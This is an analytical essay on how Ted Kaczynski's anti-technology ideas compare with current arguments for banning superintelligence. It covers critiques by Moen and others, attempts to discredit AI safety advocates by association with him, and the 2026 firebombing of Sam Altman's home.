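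The ozone layer is a better counterexample. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that cooled most refrigerators, destroyed the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Kaczynski listed ozone depletion among the harms whose outcome nobody knew (169). A few months after the manifesto appeared, rich countries almost completely stopped making CFCs, and poorer ones followed by 2010. People still have refrigerators, and many now run on isobutane, which some manufacturers had used before CFCs existed. The ozone layer should recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

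The phase-out had problems. Some factories in eastern China secretly kept using one of the banned gases after 2010, until scientists detected the emissions. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to restrict those too. This gives some support to Kaczynski's complaint that each technical solution creates new problems. But people still removed a harmful part of modern technology without giving up the rest.

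Kaczynski anticipated cases like this. He conceded that the system might solve its environmental problems, because it has a long-term interest in doing so, but said that it has no such interest in preserving freedom (139). This distinction is reasonable, and it helps people who want to ban superintelligence. No company or government has an interest in human extinction, so if extinction is a real danger, they have the same reason to prevent it that they had to save the ozone layer. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case, because organisations may do better with AI than with people until people have lost their influence.

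### Why AI is harder to separate

Manufacturers could replace CFCs because other chemicals could cool a refrigerator without destroying ozone. But much of what makes a general-purpose AI model dangerous also makes it useful. A model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software for the bank to repair can also find them for a thief. AI also has no natural boundary like the one between editing blood cells and editing embryos. Scher and colleagues instead draw the line by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, and they admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

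This boundary also shifts as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. A developer could then build a model as capable as one at today's prohibited level without even needing approval. They also cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design that most language models use, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the same rate.

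If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try, so they propose restricting research on AI algorithms as well, though they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think inspectors could check compliance, partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. They also hope the restrictions would do almost no damage outside AI, but concede that they may have to be "somewhat broad" within it.

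Kaczynski would have recognised this pattern, in which a limit on training is useless without a limit on research, and would have expected the restrictions to keep growing until they covered most of technology. They might well grow to include some kinds of computer chip, but the proposal gives no reason to restrict chemistry, farming or medicine, which are not used to train superintelligences.

Nielsen fears that science will eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could follow to cause a global catastrophe, and that superintelligence would speed up their discovery. Even a perfectly obedient AI would not remove this danger. The only protection against some of these recipes might be to suppress the branches of science that lead to them. Nielsen proposes accelerating safety along with capability, including kinds of safety that companies have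 no commercial reason to provide. If he is right about the recipes, that may not be enough, and a ban on superintelligence would only postpone the problem.

### Moen's critique

In a 2019 *Bioethics* article, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen examined the unstated values Kaczynski relied on. Moen points out that Kaczynski considers almost only the harms of technology, although global life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Moen suspects that Kaczynski gave the benefits little or no value, though Kaczynski may have thought everybody already knew about them.

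Moen's evidence is that Kaczynski judged similar misfortunes by different standards. Kaczynski conceded that primitive people were powerless against disease, but said they could accept it stoically because it was nobody's fault, whereas modern society imposes its dangers on people. Moen asks why people in industrial societies can't be stoical too. Kaczynski worried about power plants failing but not about rains failing, and about oppressive bureaucracies but not about oppressive tribes. Although he had gone to live in the woods himself, he gave industrial society no credit for letting people leave it, because he held that an opportunity loses its value when society grants it.

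Kaczynski also assumed that if humanity kept its technology, it would either be wiped out or live in comfortable captivity, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Moen says that Kaczynski gave no argument for this, and that it fits badly with his belief that no society can predict its own development. The first criticism is slightly unfair, since the argument from competition is a reason to expect extermination, though a weak one.

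Moen thinks these assumptions explain why Kaczynski, who was so cynical about planning, proposed a worldwide revolution. If every technological future is worth avoiding whatever it takes, and almost nothing in pre-industrial life counts as bad, people have nothing to lose by trying. He compares this to trying to escape from a concentration camp, which may be worth doing even if it will probably fail. Moen adds that to prevent anyone from rebuilding industry, the revolutionaries would have to destroy every advanced library and every computer with scientific articles on it, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education.

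Kaczynski has a partial defence against the charge of double standards. Many people would mind being locked indoors by someone more than being snowed in for the same length of time, and some philosophers define freedom as not being under another person's power. But this only supports counting domination as a harm and gives no reason to ignore disease. Stoicism also doesn't help babies, roughly a quarter of whom died in their first year before modern medicine.

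Moen still agrees with Kaczynski that nobody can foresee what a major technology will do, just as nobody foresaw that the printing press would trigger the Reformation. He also agrees that groups that hold back from using a technology lose ground to groups that don't. He finds similar worries in Bostrom and in the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who thinks humans evolved for life in small tribes and cannot safely handle modern weapons. Bostrom and Savulescu recommend more research on catastrophic risks, stronger institutions and international cooperation, and Savulescu would add surveillance and biological treatments to make people more cooperative. Moen finds recommendations like these far more promising than Kaczynski's, though Kaczynski would have seen Savulescu's additions as part of the problem he wanted to end.

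Moen rejects the theory as a whole because its conclusion depends on unusual values that Kaczynski never defended. He challenges Kaczynski's sympathisers either to defend those values or to reach the same conclusion without them. Arguments that AI could cause extinction don't have this problem, because nearly every moral view counts the death of everyone as terrible, though they may still be wrong about the facts. Moen's objection applies more to arguments about gradual disempowerment in which people lose their influence but remain safe and comfortable, because proponents then have to explain why influence matters so much.

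### How narrow the gap can get

Some opponents of AI take positions closer to Kaczynski's than those in the table. Stop AI, an American protest group, wants a permanent ban on AI that could match or exceed general human abilities. Others object to AI's effects on artists, jobs or electricity use, and would still object even if AI were proven unable to escape human control.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a more important case because it has so many signatories and no end date. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that it calls for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Broad scientific consensus may never arrive, since experts who disagree about superintelligence now may still disagree in fifty years. Scher and colleagues would want to see a years-long record of solving safety problems, and say leaders might also wait for solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. In the meantime,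 governments would have to track chips and question researchers. A critic could reasonably say that people who support all this have accepted Kaczynski's reasoning for one technology and have no principled reason not to extend it to others. Nielsen feels some pressure to extend it himself, since he writes that science and technology as a whole seem to be the fundamental threat.

The best reply to the comparison is that most supporters of a ban on superintelligence would lose their main reason for it if researchers showed convincingly that superintelligence was safe and would stay under human control. Kaczynski would have been unmoved, because he objected even to a future in which machines did all the work and kind rulers looked after everybody. He would also have hated the ban, which needs powerful governments, international inspectors and monitoring devices inside computer chips.

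This reply does not apply to everyone. Someone who would oppose even a safe superintelligence because it would leave people with nothing worthwhile to do shares Kaczynski's view of what matters in life, but need not want to destroy industrial society.

A ban without an end date is also more vulnerable to Kaczynski's claim that no law gives permanent protection. Many laws have lasted longer than a ten-year pause would need to, but a ban that stays in place until there is consensus may have to last indefinitely. Scher and colleagues accept that their ban might not last that long, and that world leaders could one day have to decide whether to abandon it because they suspected someone was secretly building a superintelligence.

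## Use of the Unabomber's name against AI safety advocates

Kaczynski died in June 2023, less than two weeks after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, linked him to the signatories' cause in an article called *The Unabomber Was an AI Doomer, Obviously*. "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. The article names no living doomers, but it is probably the most developed attempt to use Kaczynski's reputation against AI safety.

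### The Pessimists Archive article

The article begins by summarising Kaczynski's scenarios, from dependence on machines to rule by a small elite. The author expects these to sound "very familiar" to anyone who has followed current concerns about AI.

The summary is accurate enough, and it is evidence that Kaczynski wrote about AI and feared some of what people fear now. But the article makes the resemblance look closer by saying that the elite controls "the most powerful models" and may set up "automated luxury communism", phrases Kaczynski did not use. The word "obviously" in the title is also hard to defend, because his case against industrial society never depended on AI.

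Pessimists Archive points out that Kaczynski thought machines were already making people obsolete, and that Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work*, also from 1995, made a similar prediction. Twenty-eight years later, more people had jobs than ever before, partly because the population had grown. But the American unemployment rate was also lower, at 3.6% in June 2023 compared with 5.6% in June 1995.

This counts against paragraph 175 of the manifesto, where Kaczynski claimed that a surplus of less able workers was already growing. It has little bearing on paragraphs 172 to 174, which suppose that machines can do everything better than people, because no such machine existed in those 28 years. The argument that a misaligned AI might seize control also does not depend on anyone losing a job first.

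The author argues that Kaczynski was right about pollution but wrong to oppose technologies such as nuclear power that could reduce it, because "technological stasis is almost never the answer". Similarly, the author argues that over-regulating powerful AI would almost certainly increase the risk of a few people controlling it, and blames over-regulation on "the very AI doomerism Kaczynski amplifies". If AI disrupts the job market, the author would rather change how employers judge skills and hire people than prohibit AI.

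The article associates people who wanted to regulate AI with Kaczynski without showing that he influenced any of them, and he thought reform was useless anyway. It also does not explain why regulation would concentrate power. One reasonable explanation is that large companies can afford the lawyers and audits that rules require, while small ones cannot. But that argument does not depend on Kaczynski's writing, and whether it holds depends on the rule. A limit on the largest training runs, for example, would mainly restrict the largest companies.

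Some readers objected in the comments. One called the "ravings of the deranged" negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI, since a stopped clock is right twice a day. Another agreed that halting all technical progress is almost never right, but said that people could do without progress in a few exceptionally dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. This reader said that people could pause AI until safety research caught up and continue work on fusion reactors and organ printing. This is the best reply to the article's conclusion, because "stasis" does not describe a pause in one technology. A third comment said only, "He was right, though." Other readers were more sympathetic to the article. One, commenting on the newsletter, expected somebody to build a monument to the Unabomber soon, perhaps with money from a "Green New Deal".

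The author also makes a more general argument, that people always think this time is different. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) develops this much further, tracing popular forecasts of technological doom to the end of the First World War, when writers everywhere began to fear that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Fears of nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming followed, and civilisation has survived. Even so, Palladium accepts that people should judge each forecast's reasoning separately from the trend.

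A long run of failed forecasts is a better reason for scepticism than Kaczynski's crimes, because it at least concerns how reliable such forecasts are. But it is weaker evidence against forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. The record would consist entirely of failures however great the danger had been. Some of the fears were also partly right. A few writers between the world wars predicted the indiscriminate bombing of cities, which happened, although it did not end civilisation.

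### Few direct comparisons

Published examples of a prominent opponent likening a named AI safety advocate to Kaczynski are rare. No well-documented case involves Bostrom, PauseAI, or Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. Anonymous social media users have probably made the comparison many times. One newcomer to an online forum wrote that Kaczynski had sent bombs to AI researchers, that Yudkowsky encourages bombing data centres, and that the two had different ideas but the same goals. The moderators rejected the post. It is wrong about the goals, because Yudkowsky hopes for a highly technological future, and misleading about the bombing, because he had written about governments enforcing a treaty.

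The economist Michael Edesess made a more thoughtful comparison in *Was the Unabomber Right About the Dangers of AI?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023), a review of a book by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Edesess complained that Suleyman's warnings were vague. He thought the passage that Bill Joy had quoted in 2000 stated the same risk better than anything else he had read. He then revealed that Kaczynski had written it, and suggested that Kaczynski might be "Exhibit A" of the risk of taking warnings about AI too seriously.

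Edesess objected to the passage because no being can do everything better than every other. Green plants, for example, can photosynthesise and people cannot. This takes Kaczynski too literally, since a machine could replace every office worker without being able to photosynthesise. Edesess still did not conclude that people should ignore the warnings, and he approved of AI developers who wanted to slow down because they did not understand how their own systems worked.

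Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. In the first, on 15 September, he said that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. In the second, he called those two and Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who argue for world government, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). Neither Reason nor Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* reports that he mentioned Kaczynski. Thiel knows Kaczynski's work, and borrowed its division of goals into easy, hard and impossible ones in his book *Zero to One* (2014).

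Thiel's Antichrist is nearly the opposite of Kaczynski. Space Daily reported that Thiel's Antichrist warns of existential risk nonstop and calls for strong regulation. He promises "peace and safety", and frightened people let him rule the world. *EA as Antichrist*, an online summary of Thiel's views, quotes Thiel as saying that the Antichrist probably presents himself as a great humanitarian and philanthropist. Kaczynski lived alone in a cabin and wanted no large governments, let alone a world government.

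Some of Thiel's worry is reasonable, since even the researchers who drafted a treaty against superintelligence accept that governments might abuse it. But neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom wants to stop all science. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* quotes a statement in which Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief. Thiel started funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Thiel had repeated the lectures near the Vatican and co-written two essays on the subject.

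Other investors and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, have used different insults. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Marc Andreessen reposted a thread in which Matt Parlmer, the founder of a company in Michigan, told "Doomer people" that everybody was now ready to bounce them out of polite company. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Beff Jezos, replied that their plan had always been to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt" (Fortune, 2023). Later, when AI safety campaigners offered video makers a free month-long residency, Andreessen called the inner circle of doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" and Verdon accused the campaigners of "creating UGC psyop factories", meaning factories for user-made propaganda. Clarke quotes both in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*.

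Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the people who warn of an AI apocalypse "apocalyptic cults", according to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. He worried that they depress people into giving up and awaiting their fate. None of these descriptions fits Kaczynski, who made no money from his warnings and did not wait passively for the end. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, some critics accused AI safety advocates of encouraging violence, as in The Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology*, but the attacker had himself warned about AI, which made him a more obvious example than Kaczynski.

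### Kaczynski's face on a billboard

Eleven years before the Pessimists Archive article, the Heartland Institute used Kaczynski's name much more crudely. In May 2012, Heartland, a libertarian think tank in Chicago that disputes mainstream climate science, put his police photograph on a digital billboard beside an expressway with the caption "I still believe in Global Warming. Do you?" It planned further billboards with the murderer Charles Manson, Fidel Castro and Osama bin Laden. According to Bangor Daily News' *Plug pulled on controversial global warming billboard* (2012), Heartland said it chose these men because they had publicly called global warming a crisis and demanded drastic action.

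In its press release, Heartland justified the billboard by claiming that what these "murderers and madmen" had said "differs very little" from what spokespersons for the United Nations and others said (reproduced in Legal Planet's *Murderers, Tyrants, Global Warming and the Heartland Institute*, 2012). The billboard showed only the face and the question, but the release also included a disclaimer, which HuffPost (2012) quotes: "Of course, not all global warming alarmists are murderers or tyrants".

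Heartland's comparison had little factual basis. National Wildlife Federation's *Heartland suggests and quickly retracts that believing in climate change puts you* (2012) notes, citing E&E News, that the words "climate change", "global warming" and "carbon" do not appear in the manifesto. Kaczynski mentioned the greenhouse effect in paragraph 169, but only to say that nobody knew what would come of it. Pessimists Archive had a much better basis for its article, since Kaczynski wrote several paragraphs about intelligent machines.

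The billboard went up on a Thursday afternoon and came down about a day later, after allies and opponents had complained. James Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman due to headline Heartland's annual conference, refused to attend if the campaign continued. Anthony Watts, who runs a blog sceptical of climate science, thought Heartland was suffering from "battle fatigue". Joe Bast, Heartland's president, described the billboard as an emotional appeal to people who were not following the debate. Heartland called it an experiment and said, "We do not apologize for running the ad," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Heartland Pulls Billboard Comparing Warming Science to Mass Murder* (2012). The Christian Science Monitor's *Heartland Institute's digital billboards make bombastic comparisons* reported Bast's complaint that the experiment had led climate scientists and activists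 to engage in "uncivil name-calling".

Estimates of what the billboard cost the Heartland Institute vary. The insurer State Farm and the drinks company Diageo withdrew their support within days. Together with General Motors, which had already left, they accounted for an estimated $180,000 in lost funding for the year, according to Mongabay's *Heartland Institute losing major corporate sponsors* (2012). Later that month, Mother Jones' *Heartland Institute in Financial Crisis After Billboard Controversy* (2012) put the loss of corporate money at $825,000 or more. That was 35% of what Heartland had expected from companies, and all but one of its Washington staff also left, according to Grist's *Heartland Institute going broke due to dickish billboard campaign*. Scholars and Rogues, a hostile blog, put the lost corporate donations at $1.315 million in *Bast responds to Laden et al's criticism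 of the Heartland Institute* (2013).

The billboard did not cause all of this, since a leak of internal documents had embarrassed Heartland earlier in the year. Bast acknowledged a heavy cost but also blamed his own poor fundraising. By 2013 he was denying that the billboard had equated people who accept climate science with serial killers.

### A murderer's agreement as evidence

Guilt by association means treating a claim as false or disreputable because a disreputable person also held it. A likelihood ratio shows how little it proves. This is the probability of observing some fact if a claim is true, divided by the probability of observing it if the claim is false:

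new odds = old odds × P(fact | claim true) / P(fact | claim false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that people will lose control of AI, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and then learns that Kaczynski expected it. She should multiply her odds by the chance that he would believe this if it were true, divided by the chance that he would believe it if it were false. If both chances are 30%, the ratio is 1 and her estimate should not change. If he was a slightly bad judge, with a 27% chance of believing it if it was true and 30% if it was false, the ratio is 0.9, her odds become 0.225, and her estimate falls to about 18%. If his mathematical talent made him a slightly good judge, with a ratio of 1.1, her estimate rises to about 22%.

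To bring her estimate down to 5%, the ratio would have to be about 0.21, meaning that Kaczynski would have to have been nearly five times as likely to believe the claim if it was false as if it was true. If he were that reliably wrong, his statements would be useful evidence, because people could believe the opposite of whatever he told them.

The evidence is weaker still because opponents of the belief went looking for a murderer who held it. If ten million people hold a belief and one person in ten thousand is a murderer, about a thousand murderers will hold it. Someone looking for a murderer to put on a billboard will almost certainly find one whether the belief is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1.

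A person's character matters more when his word is the only evidence for a claim. Kaczynski had no special knowledge of AI, and he offered reasoning about what people might do, which readers can check for themselves. If he had instead claimed to have seen a dangerous machine in a laboratory, readers would have needed to ask whether he was honest and sane.

Someone's record of predictions is also more relevant to judging their warnings than their criminal record. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* (2026) calls AI doomerism "the climate template" and points out that some of the same people warned about both climate change and AI. Bill McKibben, for example, wrote an early popular book on global warming and signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. If such people had usually been wrong about the climate, that would be a modest reason to doubt them about AI. But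 The Dossier picks failed predictions such as an ice-free Arctic and ignores the global temperature, which has risen roughly as climate models projected. McKibben is also not the source of the argument about AI, so discrediting him would barely weaken it.

### Whether the warning is dangerous

Kaczynski's history is more relevant to how people might use a claim than to whether it is true. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk, and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Abrams notes that Kaczynski justified his bombs by the need to prevent a disaster, and says that he has inspired many anti-technology extremists. According to GNET, a network that studies extremism and technology, a man was in detention in Rome in early 2026 for allegedly planning terrorist acts under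 Kaczynski's influence.

Some people who worry about AI have seen the same danger. *Death and Desperation*, a post on an AI safety forum, warned that someone who felt he had run out of options might see attacking a data centre as his only hope. The post, which early readers voted down, also asked how the community could prevent this.

Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone over it, so belief in a coming catastrophe cannot be enough by itself to make people violent. Her argument is stronger for AI than for the Last Judgment, because particular people are building AI and their names and addresses are easy to find. Anyone who warns that a few companies are about to kill everybody should therefore expect some unstable listeners, and has good reason to condemn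 violence clearly and avoid exaggeration. The comparison with Kaczynski is fair if it is limited to this point.

The charge is much less fair when aimed at AI safety advocates in particular. Most of the apocalyptic remarks that Abrams quotes come from leaders of the technology industry, including Altman, Musk and Thiel. People who promote AI may contribute as well. Experts interviewed by Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, warned that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. *Beyond Misuse*, a 2026 counterterrorism article, places Kaczynski in a line of technology-related violence going back to the Luddites. It divides grievances about AI into economic grievances, grievances about the power of states and institutions, and grievances about social and personal life, and does not list fear of extinction. Someone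 who lost a job to a machine might turn violent without having heard of superintelligence.

A warning can be true even if spreading it is dangerous. If engineers find that a dam is about to fail, the town needs to know, even though someone may threaten the people who built it. Comparing the engineers to a murderer would not reduce the danger. Moen more usefully recommends that academic philosophers examine the ideas that motivate violence. A reader who already finds Kaczynski persuasive is more likely to change his mind if someone shows him where the argument fails.

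### The prophet of AI

Kaczynski's admirers make the opposite mistake when they treat his predictions as a reason to trust the rest of his theory. *‘He might not be wrong’* (Taylor, 2023), published in Fortune two days after Kaczynski's death, takes its title from a tweet by Musk about Kaczynski's view of technology's effects on society. Joe Allen, who writes against merging humans with machines, agreed in *“The Unabomber” Ted Kaczynski Pulls the Plug* (2023): "Musk is right. And so was Ted." Allen thought ChatGPT, AI-generated art and military drones showed that events were unfolding much as Kaczynski had predicted, "at least according to the hype". Blaze Media's *'Uncle Ted' Kaczynski?* credits him with "scarily accurate predictions".

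*Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* (Danaylov, 2025) asks whether Kaczynski was a "Prophet of AI Catastrophe" and one of the first thinkers to seriously predict such risks. Danaylov quotes the passage about people letting machines make more of their decisions and adds, "In other words: the Singularity." But the passage describes a gradual drift, not an explosion of machine intelligence. Kaczynski was also far from the first to predict such risks, as Danaylov partly acknowledges by mentioning Samuel Butler.

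Kaczynski's predictions are less impressive than they look because his scenarios cover almost everything that could happen. Blaze Media mentions fears that control of AI could become "excessive or inadequate", and Kaczynski has a scenario for each. A generous assumption is that one of his scenarios had a 90% chance of fitting events if he had real foresight and an 80% chance if he was guessing. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a match would be no stronger as evidence than his crimes are.

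Kaczynski made a narrower and riskier prediction that people would hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better. He deserves some credit if it comes true. But admirers who count that prediction should also count his prediction of a surplus of workers, which had not appeared by 2023. Pessimists Archive emphasises that failure, while Danaylov and Allen leave it out.

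Even if Kaczynski's forecast were perfect, it would not justify his remedy or show that freedom requires what he called the power process. Allen writes that agreeing with the argument does not mean endorsing the terrorism, and he rejects Kaczynski's belief that the outcome is inevitable. Samuel Hammond, an economist interviewed by Blaze Media, takes the risks of rapid innovation seriously but thinks Kaczynski was wrong to believe that people could force themselves backwards. Hammond says people still have "many degrees of freedom" in what they design and which future they choose.

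## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, who was carrying a document about AI and human extinction. Until then, people had mostly compared Kaczynski's ideas with those of AI safety advocates, but now they could also compare his bombings with this attack. Nearly everything known about the attack comes from police, prosecutors and journalists, and no court is known to have ruled on whether Moreno-Gama did it.

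### The allegations

In *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a federal affidavit sworn on 13 April, FBI agent Alexis Villalobos wrote that at about 3:37 a.m. surveillance cameras recorded Moreno-Gama throwing a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The device set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair, and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices on him. Nobody was hurt at either place.

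The document, which Villalobos believes Moreno-Gama wrote, had three parts. The first was headed "Your Last Warning", followed by Moreno-Gama's name. In it, the author said he had killed or attempted to kill Altman. If he was going to urge others to kill, he wrote, "then I must lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of people who apparently ran or invested in AI companies. The second part was about the danger of extinction. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he survived, to take it as a divine sign and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas that day.

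If he did write "Your Last Warning", his stated reason for violence differed slightly from Kaczynski's. Kaczynski said he killed people because nobody would otherwise notice his writing, whereas this author wanted to prove that he was sincere. Kaczynski also signed with the initials of an invented group and avoided capture for 17 years, while "Your Last Warning" gives its author's full name, which he seems to have expected everyone to learn.

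### The state of the case

The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm. The first carries between five and 20 years in prison and the second up to ten, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The "firearm" in the complaint is the firebomb, because the statute counts incendiary devices as firearms. Some news reports mistakenly described this as a charge of possessing an unregistered gun. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that a hotel housekeeper found a gun two days after the attack in a room registered to Moreno-Gama, but the complaint does not mention that gun.

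California has separately charged him with eight offences, including two counts of attempted murder, with Altman and a security guard as the alleged victims, Courthouse News reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

The defense and prosecution mainly dispute the defendant's state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She told reporters that he has a history of autism and mental illness and was in an acute mental health crisis. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental illness and he had understood what he believed his mission to be. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack planned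 and targeted.

These accounts are partly compatible, since a person can be psychotic and still book a hotel and carry out a plan. The difference between them matters for the attempted murder charges because prosecutors must prove that he intended to kill. The document looks like their best evidence of intent, if a jury accepts that he wrote it and meant it.

By July the court had heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment. His lawyers had earlier been seeking diversion, but Ward said they were not pursuing it for now. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At the 8 July hearing, the judge scheduled the preliminary hearing, which decides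 whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. As of December 2026 no verdict is known in either case, and the law presumes him innocent.

In their latest statements, officials had not determined whether the attack was domestic terrorism or whether he had help. Federal prosecutors said in April that they would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him, although the call is weak evidence of that.

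### What he had said before April

Mills (2026), a journalist, recounts in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* that he interviewed Moreno-Gama in January, three months before the attack, for a podcast series on the effort to build artificial general intelligence. Moreno-Gama was then 19, worked part-time, took classes at a community college, and was afraid that AI would wipe out humanity.

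Mills and his colleagues had found him on the Discord server of the protest group Stop AI, where he had asked whether he would be banned for talking about violence. When one of the reporters privately asked him to elaborate, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024.

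This remark fits poorly with Ward's description of her client. She said he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger from AI, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He could have held these views at different times, or said one thing in public and another in private. He may also have been only showing off to a reporter, since people say many violent things online that they never act on.

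Moreno-Gama's username on the Stop AI server was "Butlerian Jihadist". In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, the Butlerian Jihad is an ancient war in which humans destroyed all thinking machines, and many readers take the name as a tribute to Samuel Butler. A character in the first novel, from 1965, says that people once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but other people with machines then enslaved them. This combines the two scenarios that Kaczynski later set out in paragraphs 173 and 174. The people of *Dune* banned thinking machines but kept other technology, such as spaceships, which is closer to what AI safety advocates want than to what Kaczynski wanted. The username is weak evidence of Moreno-Gama's own views, since he may simply have liked the books.

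He had also used PauseAI's Discord server. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that PauseAI told the authorities he was not a member and had posted there several times two years earlier. Anybody can join a chat server, so his presence on two of them shows that he looked for people who shared his fear, not that they taught him to be violent. His question about being banned suggests that he expected Stop AI's moderators to object.

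None of this connects Moreno-Gama with Kaczynski. Villalobos does not mention Kaczynski in the complaint, although she quotes only a few lines of the document and says she left out facts she did not need to justify an arrest. Abrams discusses both men in her article on apocalyptic rhetoric but does not claim that Moreno-Gama had read Kaczynski. The closest link is through Mangione, because an account in his name on a book review site had given the manifesto four stars out of five. But Mangione was famous for the killing he was accused of, and Moreno-Gama could have wanted to imitate it without knowing what Mangione read.

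### The arrest in Rome

About a week before the attack on Altman's home, Italian police arrested a man who had allegedly taken Kaczynski as his model. The 25-year-old, from the province of Teramo, was enrolled in political science in Rome. According to Sky TG24's *Pianificava azioni terroristiche ispirate a Unabomber, arrestato* (2026), investigators accuse him of publishing instructions for making weapons and explosives, along with images of armed men and calls for violence. He allegedly praised Kaczynski's actions and wanted to destroy technological society so that people would return to a primitive state.

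He is charged with training for terrorist purposes and glorifying crime, though headlines said he had planned attacks. Nobody has accused him of carrying out an attack. According to Secolo d'Italia's *Arrestato un altro anarchico* (2026), the judge who ordered his detention described an alarming progression from announcing his intentions for the next five years, to posting images of targets, to publishing technical details. These are also allegations, and the judge's remarks come from a detention order, not a verdict.

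Police described him as a "primitivist and accelerationist" anarchist. "Accelerationist" here means wanting to hasten the collapse of society, almost the opposite of its meaning among technology investors. Kaczynski also wanted a collapse, but he quarrelled with the primitivists.

### Fear of extinction and hatred of technology

The two men are accused of wanting different things. The document in San Francisco was about AI, and its author blamed the people who build and finance it. If he had become convinced that AI was safe, or if the companies had stopped, he would have lost his stated reason to attack anyone. The man in Rome is accused of wanting to bring down all of technological society, which would include even a perfectly safe AI. His alleged targets included data centres, American investment companies and essential public services.

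Fear of extinction and hatred of technology can each lead someone to violence against the AI industry. Kaczynski acted out of hatred of technology, and his case never depended on AI. Comparing Moreno-Gama with him because both wrote about AI and are linked to attacks overlooks this distinction between motives.

The routes meet most obviously in their targets. Investors appear both on the list in San Francisco and among the alleged targets of the man in Rome. Data centres appeal to both kinds of attacker. *Così la minaccia anarchica sta rialzando la testa* (Birolini, 2026) describes a report to parliament in which Italy's intelligence services warned that anarchists might attack them. The reasons they gave were that anarchists see AI as a military tool and a new way for capitalists to enrich themselves and exploit people, and that data centres harm the environment. They did not list extinction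 as a reason. If nobody claimed responsibility for an attack on a data centre, it would be hard to infer the motive from the choice of target.

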